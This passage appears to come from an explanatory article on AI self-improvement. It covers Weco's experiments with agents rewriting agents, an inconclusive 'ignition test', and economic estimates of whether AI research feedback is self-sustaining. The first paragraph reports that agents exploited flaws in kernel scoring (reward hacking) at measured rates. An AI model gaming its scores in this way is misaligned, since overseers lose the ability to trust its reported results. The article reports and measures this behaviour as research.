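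The gains carried over to new tasks. The final agent matched or beat the commercial one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. It also exploited flaws in the scoring of kernels less often, at a rate of 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original agent and 39 per cent for the commercial one, even though the search had never selected for this. A stronger search evidently doesn't have to produce more reward hacking if a hidden test is used to choose what to keep.

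In the main run, however, Weco's commercial agent wrote all the rewrites of the agent being improved. To find out whether gains compound, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the main run and had it write the rewrites in three new runs of 50 steps. The commercial agent wrote the rewrites in three other runs from the same starting point.

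The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the commercial one. The improved agent reached grades around 0.78 after about 20 steps, while the commercial one took about 40, so the improved agent may have been a faster editor. With only three runs with each agent, Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

Overall, the gains in these experiments seem to level off rather than compound. In Weco's main run, five of the seven successful rewrites came in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. In the ignition test, the improved agent made little further progress after its first 20 steps. But seven rewrites are too few to establish a trend, and a system that could also retrain its language model might go further, though it would need much more computing. Testing the rewritten agents already cost more than proposing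 the changes.

### Estimates of the overall effect

You can't tell from the speed of AI progress alone whether gains are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress can be rapid even when this feedback is too weak to sustain itself, for example because companies are buying more chips. The feedback can also become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices progress accelerating.

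*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure the feedback directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. For the loop to sustain itself, 4.5 extra points must therefore make AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point.

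The paper uses reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual gain in research productivity since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, 4.5 points make research just under 1.5 times as productive. If nothing else grew, the next doubling would then take about a third longer than the last. The paper concludes that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining itself, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

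This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table below varies that rate, using estimates the paper cites, and keeps the paper's other figures.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | 7 per cent |

If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort has grown only threefold, the observed 9 per cent is already above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster. The paper quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return on it, which would raise the threshold again.

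The estimate of 9 per cent is also uncertain. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported roughly a fourfold gain, also based on people's own estimates. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day by mid-2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, while people were still needed to choose which problems to work on.

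Even a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress only modestly if computing remained a bottleneck. The economics paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that third became four times as productive and the other two thirds stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.33 times.

None of these figures measures scored search on its own, because engineers use coding agents to find bugs, write tests and explain unfamiliar code as well as to try out faster versions of a program. The clearest evidence of how well models do each kind of work comes from tests that AI companies run before releasing a model. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they fail most complex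 debugging problems. Scored search is therefore probably one of the parts of AI research where machines are already strongest. If so, improving them further at scored search will add less than improving them at the parts where they are weak.

Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. According to the paper, companies should publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. A simpler option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

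Even if the loop became self-sustaining, outsiders might not be able to tell from its economic effects. The same paper describes a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. It cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A narrow acceleration would probably still make AI better at coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. An AI system could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while remaining of little use to most businesses.
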